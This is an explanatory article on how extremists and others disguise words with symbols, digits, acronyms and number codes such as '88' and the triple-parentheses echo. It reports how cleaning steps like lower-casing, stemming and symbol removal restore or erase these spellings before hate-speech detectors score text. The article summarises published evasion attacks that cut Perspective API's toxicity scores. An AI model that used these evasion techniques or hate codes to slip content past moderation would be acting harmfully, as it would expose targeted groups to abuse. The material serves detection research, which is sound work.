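# Coded spellings in extremist speech and how text cleaning hides them from detectors

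## How a detector reads text and why the text is cleaned first

A coded spelling is a deliberate misspelling, symbol substitution or abbreviation that readers understand but a filter may miss. People who post hate speech use coded spellings to get past detectors, the programs that score or label a message as hateful, toxic or extremist. Before a message reaches the detector, another program usually cleans the text by putting it in lower case, stripping symbols, cutting word endings and sometimes correcting the spelling. These steps are suited to accidental misspellings. Applied to a coded spelling, they can restore the intended word so the detector can recognize it, or remove the last trace of that word.

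Changing one character in an insult can sharply lower a detector's toxicity score. In *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) describe a sentence asking people to stop being "stupid", which Perspective, a free Google service for scoring comments, rated 86% toxic. With "stup*d" in place of "stupid", the sentence scored 8%. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, altered the insults in nine phrases from Perspective's demonstration website. The original phrases scored between 79% and 91%, and the altered versions scored between 2% and 20%. These cases are hand-picked, and the attack consists of trying changes until one works. Gong and colleagues also ran a broader test, in which a program inserted random errors into the most toxic word in each of 2,380 comments. Predicted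 toxicity fell by 32%, a serious loss but much smaller than in the hand-picked cases.

Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective API, stopped taking new requests after February and will close the service after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Nobody could have reproduced the old scores anyway. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 241 papers that use or study the service, describes how Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a log of changes. On one standard collection of test prompts, a later version labelled 49% fewer prompts as toxic than an earlier one. The 8% therefore describes only one model in the late 2010s, but the mechanism behind it still exists, and it starts with how a program turns words into numbers.

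### From words to numbers

The simplest method is to split each message into tokens, usually words, and count them. Each message becomes a row of counts, with a column for every word in the training messages. The detector learns a weight for each column from messages that people have already labelled, so "stupid" gets a high weight if it occurs mostly in abusive messages. "Stup*d" gets none of that weight, because it is a different string. Kowsari, Jafari Meimandi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Text Classification Algorithms* that counting makes "airplane" and "aeroplane" as unrelated as any other two words.

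Many systems adjust the counts so that very common words do not dominate. The usual formula, TF-IDF, weights a term t in a message d as

W(d, t) = TF(d, t) × log(N / df(t))

where TF is the number of times the term occurs in the message, N is the number of messages and df(t) is the number of messages that contain the term. In a collection of 10,000 messages, a word found in 1,000 of them gets a factor of log 10, about 2.3 with natural logarithms. A word found in only ten gets log 1,000, about 6.9. A rare coded spelling would therefore count heavily, provided it has a column at all. Often it has none, because designers cap the list to save memory and time. Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues (2025), in *Will I Get Hate Speech?*, kept the 5,000 most frequent words. Everything else is an out-of-vocabulary word, one for which the detector has no learned representation. Some programs drop such words.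 Others, like the tweet classifier in *Multi-Lingual Cyber Threat Detection in Tweets/X Using ML, DL, and LLM* (2025), replace each of them with one shared marker, which makes a disguised slur identical to a rare surname.

Hosseini and colleagues found that Perspective gave the same toxicity score, 34%, to most misspelled and random words. They had no access to the model, but a default value for unknown strings would produce this pattern.

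An embedding replaces the single column with a list of numbers, often 100 or 300, that represents a word by the contexts it occurs in. Word2Vec, a widely used method, trains a small neural network to predict a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar numbers. This could help with coded spellings, because if enough people write "stup*d" where others write "stupid", the two strings should get similar numbers. But many projects download a ready-made table, and a common one covers 400,000 words drawn from Wikipedia and news text, where coded insults are scarce. A string without a row in the table is again out of vocabulary.

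fastText, an embedding method from Facebook, gets around the missing row by building a word from overlapping runs of characters. With runs of three, and with angle brackets marking the start and end of the word, "stupid" consists of <st, stu, tup, upi, pid and id>. "Stup*d" consists of <st, stu, tup, up*, p*d and *d>. Half the pieces match, so the disguised form inherits part of the meaning of the plain one. This works only if the asterisk is still inside the word when fastText receives it.

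Most current language models use a related idea. BERT and RoBERTa, which are common in hate speech research, split text into subword tokens, pieces of words from a fixed list that includes very short fragments. These pieces can be combined to form almost any string of ordinary characters, so very few words are out of vocabulary. Disguised words can still be hard to interpret, however. A familiar insult may be a single token with strong associations, while its disguised form breaks into fragments that also occur in thousands of harmless words. The model then has to infer the meaning from the combination of fragments and the surrounding sentence, and how well it does this depends on its training data.

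### Measuring what the detector misses

Suppose there are 100 messages and 20 of them are hateful. A detector flags 16, of which 12 are hateful and four are false positives, harmless messages flagged by mistake. Precision, the share of flagged messages that are truly hateful, is 12/16 = 0.75. Recall, the share of hateful messages that the detector flags, is 12/20 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

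F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Now suppose six of the 12 detected messages contain disguised insults instead, and the detector misses all six. It flags ten messages, six of them hateful. Precision drops to 0.60, recall to 0.30 and F1 to 0.40. An engineer then adds a spelling corrector. The detector now catches all six, but the corrector also turns unfamiliar words in eight harmless messages into insults, so those are flagged too. Recall returns to 0.60, precision falls to 0.50 and F1 rises to about 0.55. The higher F1 doesn't show how the wrong flags affect the eight people who wrote the harmless messages.

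Detectors with similar F1 scores can make different kinds of errors. Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matters*, tested several models on replies to tweets. Given only the text of the reply, logistic regression, a simple method based here on word counts, had an F1 of 0.74 and BERT had 0.70. Logistic regression had precision of 0.67 and recall of 0.85, while BERT had 0.84 and 0.59, so logistic regression wrongly flagged more replies and BERT missed more that it should have flagged.

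Another problem is that recall shows what a detector misses only as accurately as the data is labelled. The labels in that dataset came from Perspective, and a manual check found reasonable agreement with them. Any reply whose coded spelling got past Perspective would have been labelled "not abusive", and a new detector that also missed it would have been marked correct.

### The usual cleaning steps

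Text is cleaned because the evidence about a word is otherwise divided among its different forms. For example, one insult might occur 50 times in a training set: 20 times as "idiot", 12 as "idiots", eight as "Idiot", six as "IDIOT" and four as "idiot!!". A program that splits text at spaces and counts the results would have five unrelated columns, and its estimate for "idiot!!" would be based on only four occurrences. Lower-casing, removing punctuation and cutting the plural ending merge all five into one column with 50 occurrences. This also shortens the word list, which saves computing time.

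Torregrosa, Bello-Orgaz and colleagues (2021) reviewed 64 articles for *A Survey on Extremism Analysis Using Natural Language Processing* and counted how often researchers took these steps when studying extremist text. The last column of the table gives their figures.

| Step | What it does | Ordinary example | Share of the 64 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | Splits text into words or other units | "you fool" becomes "you" and "fool" | 100% |
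| Removal of symbols | Deletes punctuation, hashtags and other special characters | "fool!!!" becomes "fool" | 37.5% |
| Stop-word removal | Deletes very frequent words such as "the" and "about" | "about the fool" becomes "fool" | 35.9% |
| Stemming | Cuts word endings by rule | "studying" becomes "study" | 20.3% |
| Lower-casing | Replaces capitals with small letters | "Fool" becomes "fool" | 9.4% |
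| Lemmatization | Replaces a word by its dictionary form | "worse" becomes "bad" | 4.7% |
| Spelling correction | Replaces a string that is not in a word list by a similar string that is | "freind" becomes "friend" | not counted |

Except for tokenisation, which every such program needs, the percentages count only articles that explicitly mention a step, so the true shares are probably higher. Jihadist extremism is the most common subject in the sample, so practice in work on racist slang may differ. Even so, the combination of methods is poorly suited to finding coded spellings. Half of the articles used plain word counts, and 37.5% used dictionaries, which are fixed lists of words to look for. Neither method can recognise a spelling that is missing from the list.

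Each cleaning step has drawbacks even on innocent text. Lower-casing turns "US", the country, into "us", the pronoun, as Kowsari and colleagues note. Stemming can leave fragments that are not words. In an example from *CPC-CMS* (2025), a study of sentiment analysis, "chaos" becomes "chao" and "solution" becomes "solut". These fragments do not matter to a program that counts words, as long as the same rule cuts the training text and the incoming text. Stemming can do more harm with a language model that learned from whole sentences, so *CPC-CMS* applies it only to its simpler classifiers. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025), a psychology study, argues more generally that text cleaned in this way may suit language models badly, because developers do not usually stem or thin out the text on which they train them.

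Hate speech researchers have only partly moved away from the old cleaning pipeline, and some still apply it to models that never needed it. *Context Matters* strips symbols, numbers and all characters outside the basic English set, then stems the words, but only for its older models and not for BERT. Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi (2025), in *Efficient Hate Speech Detection*, describe a pipeline that keeps only alphabetic characters, and they found that their best model was less accurate after cleaning. *Bangla Hate Speech Classification with Fine-tuned Transformer Models* (2025) removes special characters, emojis, punctuation and stop words, although the detectors it proposes belong to the same family as BERT. By contrast, Abusaqer (2026), in *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA*, cleans minimally and keeps emoticons and punctuation patterns, arguing that heavy cleaning removes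 cues to who the target is. These papers are too few to establish which practice is more common now.

The survey by Kowsari and colleagues clearly shows the assumption behind the pipeline by listing misspellings and slang, along with stop words, among the "unnecessary words" in a data set. That assumption is reasonable for film reviews or support tickets, but when someone is trying to avoid a filter, a misspelling may be the most informative word in the message.

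### Three kinds of information in one spelling

A coded spelling carries up to three kinds of information, and cleaning affects each of them differently.

The most obvious information a coded spelling carries is the intended word. A reader who sees "stup*d" knows that it stands for "stupid", and a detector that can link the two spellings can use what it has learned about "stupid".

The disguise itself is also evidence that the writer considered the word risky, since they altered it and left the rest of the sentence alone. Gong and colleagues build on this pattern when they assume that malicious errors usually fall on sensitive keywords, whereas typos can fall anywhere. A disguise does not prove hostility, though, because people also mask an insult out of politeness or when they quote one to complain about it.

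The last kind of information is the writer's community. Some spellings circulate mainly within particular groups, so using one is a clue to where the writer has been reading. Saleh, Alhothali and Moria (2020), in *Detecting White Supremacist Hate Speech using Domain Specific Word Embedding*, describe white supremacists as using their own vocabulary, abbreviations and coded words, partly to avoid detection. An abbreviation known only on a few forums may reveal a lot about the writer's community, even in a message that contains no insult, while "stup*d" reveals almost nothing about it because anybody might write it.

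Correcting "stup*d" to "stupid" recovers the intended word but removes the disguise and any sign of the community that uses it. Deleting the asterisk leaves "stupd", which neither matches the plain word nor shows that a symbol was used deliberately. Leaving the string unchanged preserves all the information, but a detector benefits only if it can interpret the spelling. A cleaning step that helps one detector can therefore remove information that another relies on.

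### Correct the spelling or leave it

Researchers disagree about how to handle deliberate misspellings. Gong and colleagues hold that correcting them before scoring is critical. They argue that the score would not have fallen if a program had first restored "stupid", and they built a corrector that chooses among similar words by how well each fits the sentence. Researchers working on other kinds of evasive or specialised language also correct misspellings, but with hand-made dictionaries. For example, *SABIA* (2025), a tool for finding Reddit posts about opioid use, uses a dictionary made for that subject.

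Saleh and colleagues left misspellings in place because they considered them an intentional part of the writers' vocabulary. They trained word embeddings on about a million tweets from white supremacist accounts and hashtags, so that coded spellings could be learned like other words.

Hosseini and colleagues, who had demonstrated the attack, thought that a spelling check could catch many altered words but might also raise the number of false alarms. In an example from Gong and colleagues, "stupd" is one edit away from both "stupid" and "stud", so a corrector has to choose between them. For a surname, a dialect word or a term from another language, the right choice may be to change nothing.

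Much of the disagreement depends on which detector receives the corrected text. A detector that counts words from a fixed list cannot use an unknown string, so even an unreliable corrector may help it. A model trained on the community's posts may already have learned what the string means, and correction would then remove information it could have used. The remaining questions are empirical ones about how often correctors restore the word that the author meant and how many harmless words they turn into insults.

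## Which coded spellings occur and why people use them

How easily a program can restore a disguised word depends on how the writer disguised it. "Stup*d" keeps five of the six letters of "stupid", but "88", a neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler", has no letters, and a reader who doesn't already know the code cannot work it out from the digits alone.

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways people hide a sensitive meaning into 11 classes. In many of these, the writer leaves the spelling alone and uses a metaphor, a nickname, an emoji or a word from another language instead. Coded spellings belong mainly to four classes: changed letters, spelling by sound, shortening and ciphers. The classes overlap, since a writer can shorten a word and then swap one of its letters for a digit.

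The table below sorts coded spellings more finely and shows how much a reader can learn from each form about the intended word, the disguise and the writer's community. The harmless phrases come from *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025), where they illustrate similar tricks in Korean. "Mus-lim" and "dirrrty" come from Le, Ye and colleagues (2023), who built *CRYPTEXT*, a database of altered spellings that people have used online. The acronym, the number code and the parentheses are in the *Hate on Display™ Hate Symbols Database* of the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that tracks antisemitism and extremism.

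| Form | Example | Information it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped or swapped letters | "fnuny sentnece" for "funny sentence" | The intended word; the disguise looks like a typing error |
| Symbols or digits for letters | "h@te sp33ch" for "hate speech" | The intended word and the disguise |
| Inserted punctuation or spaces | "mus-lim" for "muslim" | The intended word and the disguise |
| Repeated letters | "dirrrty" for "dirty" | The intended word, often with emphasis |
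| Spelling by sound | "krazy kat" for "crazy cat" | The intended word and sometimes the community |
| Acronym | "YWNRU" for "You Will Not Replace Us" | The community, and the slogan if the reader knows it |
| Number code | "88" for "Heil Hitler" | The community, and the phrase if the reader knows it |
| Marks around a name | "(((name)))" | The community; the name itself stays in plain view |

Writers can also remove spaces. According to Pacific Standard's *‘Hate Is Way More Interesting Than That’*, researchers at Aalto University found in 2018 that Perspective scored "I hate you" at 0.91 and "IHateYou" at 0.20. A program that splits text at spaces treats "IHateYou" as one unknown word.

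People often keep a word's sound when they respell it. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, give "republikan" as an example and use the pattern to find variants automatically. They started from Soundex, an old method of indexing surnames that gives "Smith" and "Smyth" the same code. Soundex cannot handle lookalike characters, so they changed it to treat "@" as "a" and "0" as "o". They also noticed that people hyphenate, stretch and partly capitalise words, whereas programs that generate misspellings mostly swap or replace single characters. One such program made variants of five common offensive words, and only about half of the variants were in regular use on Reddit.

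Spelling correctors are of little use on acronyms. "YWNRU" is not a misspelling of any word, and the nearest entry in a word list would be unrelated to the slogan it stands for.

Number codes are harder still, because their inventors followed different rules. "88" stands for HH, since H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. "14" is the number of words in a white supremacist slogan. A California gang uses "737" because its initials, PDS, are on those telephone keys. Another group gets "43" by adding the alphabet positions of S, W and A. All of these numbers have ordinary uses (737 is also an aircraft), so a detector cannot treat them as hateful wherever they occur. A cleaning program that deletes digits removes these codes before the detector can evaluate them.

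Antisemites put triple parentheses, also known as the echo, around a name to tell each other that the person is Jewish, not to hide the name. ADL's *Echo (Parentheses)* traces the practice to a 2014 podcast that played an echo effect when someone mentioned a Jewish name. In spring 2016, some antisemites began using the marks in replies to Jewish journalists, and ADL (2016) added them to its database that June. Religious Action Center's *(((Echoes))) Send Anti-Semitic Reverberations Through the Internet* explains that the marks were difficult to track because most search engines dropped parentheses from the text. Because of this routine cleaning step, anyone who searched for a journalist's name would have found marked and unmarked mentions mixed together.

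### Why people disguise words

Most research on detectors assumes that people disguise words to get past a filter. Anyone whose posts keep disappearing has a reason to do so. In *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025), a study of far-right audio trends on TikTok, hateful captions and overlaid text predicted a post's disappearance better than hateful audio did. Users may have deleted some of those posts themselves, but the pattern is consistent with moderation that mostly checks text.

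Disguising a word to avoid detection may also keep some of the intended readers from understanding it. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) measured this trade-off with 20 sentences of Covid-19 misinformation. They used seven methods to alter increasing numbers of important words in each sentence, then asked language models to detect the misinformation and restore the original words. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, missed half of the sentences once an average of 2.7 words had been replaced with code words. Misspelling was much less effective, and the model still flagged more than 80% of the sentences at the heaviest level of alteration. It could also restore most of the misspelled words, but when a sentence contained a single code word, it recovered the original only 40% of the time.

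That experiment used language models in place of human readers, and people who share a code would do better than 40%. Even so, the results suggest that misspellings are easy to read but offer little protection against detection by a language model. They work better against a detector that counts known words, so how much misspelling a slur helps a writer evade detection depends on which detector the platform uses.

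Many people disguise words without any hateful purpose. Algospeak (from "algorithm" and "speak") is the usual name for wording meant to avoid automated moderation, whether or not the feared filter exists. Examples in *Stronger Together* (2025) include "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide" and "seggs" for "sex". People use such terms to talk about self-harm or sexual violence without losing their audience or their account. In a 2022 poll, almost one in three American social media users said they had used emojis or substitute wording to get around moderation. Fillies and colleagues point out that, unlike users of a typical secret language, people who write algospeak want as many people as possible to understand them and only the moderation software to miss the meaning.

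Harmful groups use the same methods. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes users who replace letters with symbols to keep promoting eating disorders after a platform bans their terms. Someone asking for help may use the same kind of substitution and write "suic1de".

Other codes serve mainly to show membership. According to the ADL, white supremacists sometimes form "88" with their fingers, and several of the number codes in its database belong to prison gangs. Text filters don't apply to hand signs, so filter evasion cannot explain why these codes exist, although it may help explain why people type them online.

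Some altered spellings are insults. Writers who type "democRATs" want readers to notice the capitals. Le and colleagues searched Twitter in November 2021 and found that 67% of the tweets containing "democrats" were negative. When they added altered spellings to the search, the share rose to 87%, and for "vaccine" it rose from 46% to 61%. Hostile writers evidently favor the altered forms, but lower-casing turns "democRATs" into the neutral "democrats".

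People also use coded spellings out of habit. Leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols, developed on electronic bulletin boards in the 1980s. One theory is that users invented it to get past filters that blocked discussion of hacking. People later used it as a joke, as a gaming style and to get usernames whose normal spelling was taken. A player who calls a beginner a "n00b" today is probably just following this convention.

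Some odd spellings are just mistakes. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey of the field, treats deliberate misspellings and typing errors as separate problems, and notes that some errors reveal a writer's native language. A detector that learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of hostility could therefore penalise people who write in a second language.

### Why the spelling rarely gives away the motive

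The same string can have several explanations. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) mentions "ducking" as a way to avoid censorship of a swear word, but phone keyboards are known for making the same change automatically. "Yt" can mean white people or YouTube. ADL includes "ACAB", a slogan against the police, in its database because racist skinheads use it, but warns that non-racist skinheads use it too.

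Opposing groups can quickly adopt the same symbol, as happened with the echo. After news coverage in 2016, thousands of people who opposed antisemitism put triple parentheses around their own Twitter names in solidarity. Others reversed the marks, and some antisemites then adopted the reversed version to show that they were not Jewish. A detector that treated every echo as hateful would have flagged the targets of the abuse and their supporters, and one that treated the reversed marks as friendly would soon have misclassified some antisemites.

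A misspelled insult in an otherwise perfect sentence looks deliberate, so the position of a misspelling helps a little in telling disguises from typos. But *NoisyHate* (2023), a collection of human-written variants, mentions that people sometimes alter unimportant words too.

Firoozfar and colleagues deliberately left motives out of their classification and sorted expressions only by how they hide a meaning and how a reader recovers it. Two trained annotators applied this scheme fairly consistently. Their agreement on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.85 on whether a post contained any coded language and 0.79 on the class of each expression. The researchers did not test whether the annotators would also agree on why each person wrote the post, which is much harder to judge.

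When most posts are harmless, a coded spelling can be more common in hateful posts and still appear mostly in harmless ones. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 posts are hateful, and that 10% of the hateful posts and 1% of the harmless ones contain a digit in place of a letter. That makes 100 hateful posts and 990 harmless ones, so fewer than one in ten posts with such a spelling would be hateful. The spelling is useful evidence when the rest of the message also suggests hate, but flagging posts for the spelling alone would produce mostly false positives.

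### How much extremists disguise their language

Joel Finkelstein, who co-founded the Network Contagion Research Institute, told Pacific Standard that he found words he had never heard before when he studied antisemitic language on 4chan and Gab. They included acronyms for violent slogans, a hashtag made of initials and new codewords for Jews. A 4chan post from 2016 listed substitutes for several groups, such as "skypes" for Jews, "googles" for Black people and "skittles" for Muslims. These substitutes are correctly spelled, so a spelling corrector should leave them unchanged.

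Such reports show that the codes exist, but not how common the codes are. In *Very Fine People* (2022), a study for ADL, Hemphill investigated whether white supremacists adapt their speech to avoid detection. Hemphill's team collected 274,668 posts from Stormfront, a white nationalist forum, and 755,807 posts from 2,237 Twitter accounts in a network of "alt-right" users. For comparison, the team took 509,982 comments from popular Reddit threads. All the material dates from 2015 to 2021.

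The extremists mostly used ordinary words. "White" or "whites" appeared in 19% of Stormfront posts, while most slurs for Black people and Jews appeared in only a few posts. "Jews" appeared in about one Stormfront post in 20, compared with one Reddit comment in 10,000. Extremists tended to write "whites" or "Blacks" where other people wrote "white people" or "Black people", a difference that stemming can erase. They swore less than Reddit users, and their language was much the same on Stormfront and Twitter.

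These differences were enough for a logistic regression model using only words and two-word phrases to distinguish Stormfront posts from Reddit comments with 91% accuracy. The strongest sign of a Stormfront post was "anti-white". Some of that accuracy probably comes from subject matter, since Reddit users talked more about games and entertainment. The model might do worse at separating Stormfront from an ordinary political forum.

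Hemphill also looked for the 4chan codewords on Stormfront. "Skittle" did not appear at all, and the terms most similar to "Skype" were "login" and "please send", which suggests that people were talking about the software.

This evidence suggests that extremists don't routinely disguise what they write. A polite, correctly spelled post about "white genocide" can get past a filter that looks for slurs, and correcting spelling won't help catch it. Hemphill links the lack of profanity to a deliberate strategy, because white nationalists have openly discussed trying to look respectable.

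The study is much weaker evidence about disguised slurs. Stormfront members had little reason to hide their views on a forum built for them. On Twitter, the team could collect only posts that were still up, and Twitter does not disclose what it removes. Hemphill thinks it unlikely that removals explain the shortage of profanity, but nobody outside the company can check. The codewords the team looked up were ordinary words with a second meaning, and the study gives no count of respelled slurs. Some Twitter usernames contained wordplay, including a pun on the gas chambers written as a personal name, but a detector that processes only the message text would miss it.

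### What recent counts add

Counting disguised posts is difficult because researchers have to find them first, often with a detector that the disguise may fool. Ali and colleagues instead used word embeddings to look for new terms that occur in the same contexts as known slurs, but after checking the results by hand, they rejected 36% of the words as harmless or irrelevant.

Firoozfar and colleagues labelled 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts from October 2025 to May 2026 and found coded language in 44.8% of them. They deliberately included many posts with terms that earlier studies associate with coded language, so the true share on either platform is probably much lower. They also counted euphemisms and emojis on any sensitive subject, so the share among hateful posts could be higher or lower.

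In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) came closer to counting coded spellings in abusive text, although they studied game fans, not extremists. Otome games are romance games aimed mainly at women. The researchers used a language model to find toxic posts about these games from January 2024 to May 2025 on Reddit and Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. They then extracted 4,013 different toxic words in Chinese and 606 in English, and sorted them by type of variation.

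| Type of variation | Weibo | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Slang and memes | 26.49% | 16.17% |
| Abbreviations | 6.58% | 5.11% |
| Substituted characters | 5.03% | 0.33% |
| Emojis | 1.79% | 1.16% |
| Any of these | 39.89% | 22.77% |

The totals overstate the amount of coded spelling, because most of the slang is normally spelled words such as "salty". Abbreviations and substituted characters together make up 11.6% of the toxic words on Weibo and 5.4% on Reddit. These percentages count each distinct word once, whether it occurs in 1,000 posts or only one.

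Zhang and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds because the counts exclude posts the detector missed. The English figure for substituted characters, just two words out of 606, needs even more caution. The researchers extracted English words by looking for runs of two or more letters, which would reduce "h@te" to "te" before anyone could classify it. The low figure may therefore partly reflect how they prepared the text.

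## What each cleaning step does to a coded spelling

Most pipelines clean a text in several steps, and a coded spelling that survives one step may not survive the next. Mohammad (2018), in *Is preprocessing of text really worth your time for toxic comment classification?*, tests 20 steps on 159,571 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. One of the paper's examples is "$h1+", a disguised swear word with only one letter. Lower-casing doesn't change it. Removing symbols leaves "h1", and then removing digits leaves "h". Another step drops every word that contains anything but letters, so it removes "$h1+" entirely.

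A reader might guess the word from "h1" but not from "h". Many programs would discard the "h" anyway. For example, scikit-learn's *CountVectorizer*, a common tool for turning messages into word counts, ignores one-character words by default.

The table shows the same steps applied to other coded spellings, including "13itch", also from Mohammad. The last column shows what happens if the program instead drops every word that contains a non-letter.

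| Original | Lower case, symbols deleted | Digits deleted as well | Words with non-letters dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$h1+" | "h1" | "h" | nothing |
| "h@te" | "hte" | "hte" | nothing |
| "mus-lim" | "muslim" | "muslim" | nothing |
| "13itch" | "13itch" | "itch" | nothing |
| "88" | "88" | nothing | nothing |
| "(((name)))" | "name" | "name" | nothing |
| "YWNRU" | "ywnru" | "ywnru" | "ywnru" |
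| "IHateYou" | "ihateyou" | "ihateyou" | "ihateyou" |

### Lower case, symbols and digits

Lower-casing seldom hides the intended word completely, but it removes clues to it. In "IHateYou", only the capitals show where each word begins, so after lower-casing, a program has to split "ihateyou" by searching a word list. Capitals also suggest that "YWNRU" is an acronym, while "ywnru" could be a typo.

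Deleting a symbol restores the original word if the writer inserted the symbol between letters, but not if the symbol replaced a letter. Deleting the hyphen turns "mus-lim" into "muslim", while deleting the "@" turns "h@te" into "hte", which is harder to recognise. Both deletions also remove the evidence that someone disguised the word.

The table assumes that the program joins the letters on either side of a removed symbol. CountVectorizer instead treats punctuation as a break between words, so "mus-lim" becomes "mus" and "lim", and the word stays disguised. "Stup*d" becomes "stup" and "d", and the tool then drops the "d". It also splits "anti-white", the strongest sign of a Stormfront post in Hemphill's model. By default it counts only single words, so it doesn't record that the two halves appeared together. CountVectorizer splits words this way and lower-cases them even if the designer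 adds no cleaning steps.

Removing punctuation deletes triple parentheses but leaves the word inside them intact. "An interview with (((name)))" becomes "an interview with name", which could appear in a newspaper, and no later step can restore the parentheses.

Number codes survive CountVectorizer's default settings because the tool accepts digits as parts of words. They disappear if a separate step removes digits. Poojitha, Charish and colleagues (2023) included such a step in *Classification of social media Toxic comments using Machine learning models*, as they considered numbers unnecessary for analysing text. That is fair for most dates and prices, but not for a code such as "88".

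Deleting digits can also produce a real word, as when "13itch" becomes "itch". This is arguably worse than producing a fragment such as "hte", because a spelling corrector would normally leave "itch" unchanged and a detector has probably learned to treat it as harmless.

### Stop words and rare words

Stop word lists don't normally contain coded spellings, but an earlier cleaning step can turn a coded spelling into a stop word, which is then removed. Mohammad mentions "a$$", which becomes "a" without its symbols, and "a" is on almost every stop word list.

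Stop words also provide context for the words around them. Hemphill thought it likely that white supremacists typically write "the Jews" or "the Blacks", with the article, but couldn't check because the team had already removed "the" from its data. CountVectorizer keeps stop words by default, and according to scikit-learn's documentation, the library's built-in English stop word list has several known problems.

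Removing rare words threatens coded spellings more directly. In Mohammad's comments, 65.3% of the different words occurred only once and 88.3% occurred five times or fewer. Dropping all of those would make the word list much smaller, and most of the loss would be harmless. Mohammad's examples of rare words include "khng" and "ladyofshalott", and many of the words that occurred fewer than ten times looked like names of people or places.

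Dropping rare words can also remove coded spellings, even when the word they stand for is fairly common. Mohammad lists ten spellings of a single swear word, some with asterisks, some with stretched vowels and one with its letters swapped. Suppose writers use ten spellings of an insult and each spelling occurs in four messages. If no message contains two of the spellings, the insult appears in 40 messages, but a rule that drops words found in fewer than five messages deletes all ten spellings.

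A new coded spelling is usually rare because it starts with one writer or a small group. A lower cut-off helps keep spellings that occur only a few times in the training messages, and CountVectorizer's default of one message keeps all of them. But lowering the cut-off doesn't help with a spelling that someone invents after the designer has collected the data.

### Repeated letters and acronyms

Shortening repeated letters is one of the more useful steps for coded spellings. Chhabra and Vishwakarma (2024), in *Hate Content Detection via Novel Pre-Processing Sequencing and Ensemble Methods*, give the examples "guuuuuuud" and "sweeeeeeeet". A simple program cuts each run of three or more identical letters to one letter or to two, but neither choice always works. Cutting to one turns "dirrrty" into "dirty" but "sweeeeeeeet" into "swet", while cutting to two produces "sweet" but also "dirrty".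 "Guuuuuuud" becomes "gud" or "guud", which a slang list or a spelling corrector must then change to "good".

When shortening repeated letters works, it restores the intended word and loses only the emphasis. It fails on codes that consist of repetition, such as "KKK", the initials of the Ku Klux Klan, which shrinks to "K" or "KK". Some programs shorten runs of any character, not just letters. Cutting each run to one character would then turn "(((name)))" into "(name)", which looks like an ordinary aside, and a rule that also covers pairs would turn "88" into "8".

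Expanding acronyms adds words to the text. Mohammad collected more than 7,000 acronyms and their meanings from slang websites. Such lists handle everyday abbreviations like "BTW" well, but they may lack a code used on only a few extremist forums, which then stays unchanged. Ambiguous abbreviations are riskier. If the list defines "yt" only as "YouTube", expansion turns a remark about white people into one about the video site.

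Even a correct expansion can hide a coded spelling from a detector. Suppose the expansion list contains "YWNRU" and the program writes it out as "You Will Not Replace Us". If the program then removes stop words, and its stop-word list includes "you", "will", "not" and "us", only "replace" remains. The acronym was rare and pointed strongly to one community, whereas "replace" is common in everyday writing.

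### What stemming does to unfamiliar words

Stemming has a limited effect on misspelled words because its rules apply only to particular endings. Martin Porter published the best-known set for English in 1980, and Snowball's *The Porter stemming algorithm* gives it in full. Each rule deletes or replaces an ending, often only if enough of the word remains. The measure of what remains, m, is the number of times a vowel or group of vowels is followed by a consonant or group of consonants. "Tree" has m = 0, "trouble" has m = 1 and "private" has m = 2.

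Both "white" and "whites" come out as "white". An early rule deletes the final "s" from "whites", whatever the value of m, and none of the next rules applies. Near the end, a rule deletes a final "e" if the letters before it have m greater than 1. It also deletes the "e" if m is exactly 1, unless those letters end in consonant, vowel, consonant and the last one is not w, x or y. In "white", the letters before the "e" are "whit", which has m = 1 and ends in "hit", so the "e" stays.

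Stemming usually neither repairs a misspelling nor makes it much worse. "Stupd" has none of the listed endings, so it passes through unchanged. "Krazy" becomes "krazi" and "crazy" becomes "crazi", so the two words are still one letter apart.

Stemming distorts short abbreviations more. Porter's 1980 rules reduce "PDS", the initials of the California gang behind the code "737", to "pd", which more often means "police department". His revised version, described in Snowball's *The English (Porter2) stemming algorithm*, removes a final "s" only if the word has an earlier vowel that isn't directly before the "s". It therefore leaves the "s" in "PDS", which has no vowels.

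| Word in lower case | 1980 rules | Porter2 rules |
|---|---|---|
| "whites" | "white" | "white" |
| "stupd" | "stupd" | "stupd" |
| "krazy" | "krazi" | "krazi" |
| "pds" | "pd" | "pds" |
| "us" | "u" | "us" |
| "communism" | "commun" | "communism" |

Porter2 also does not change words of one or two letters. Lowercasing can turn "US" into "us", which the 1980 rules shorten to "u", and CountVectorizer then ignores the single letter.

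The last row of the table matters for political text because the 1980 rules reduce "communism", "community" and "communication" to the same stem, "commun". Snowball added an exception for these words in 2005. The 1980 rules and Snowball give different stems for slightly over 5% of the words in Snowball's sample vocabulary.

NLTK, a widely used Python language toolkit, offers a Porter stemmer with optional deviations from the 1980 rules. A pipeline description that mentions only "Porter stemming" therefore isn't enough to tell what happened to an abbreviation. The safest check is to run a few known abbreviations through the actual program with the settings the pipeline used.

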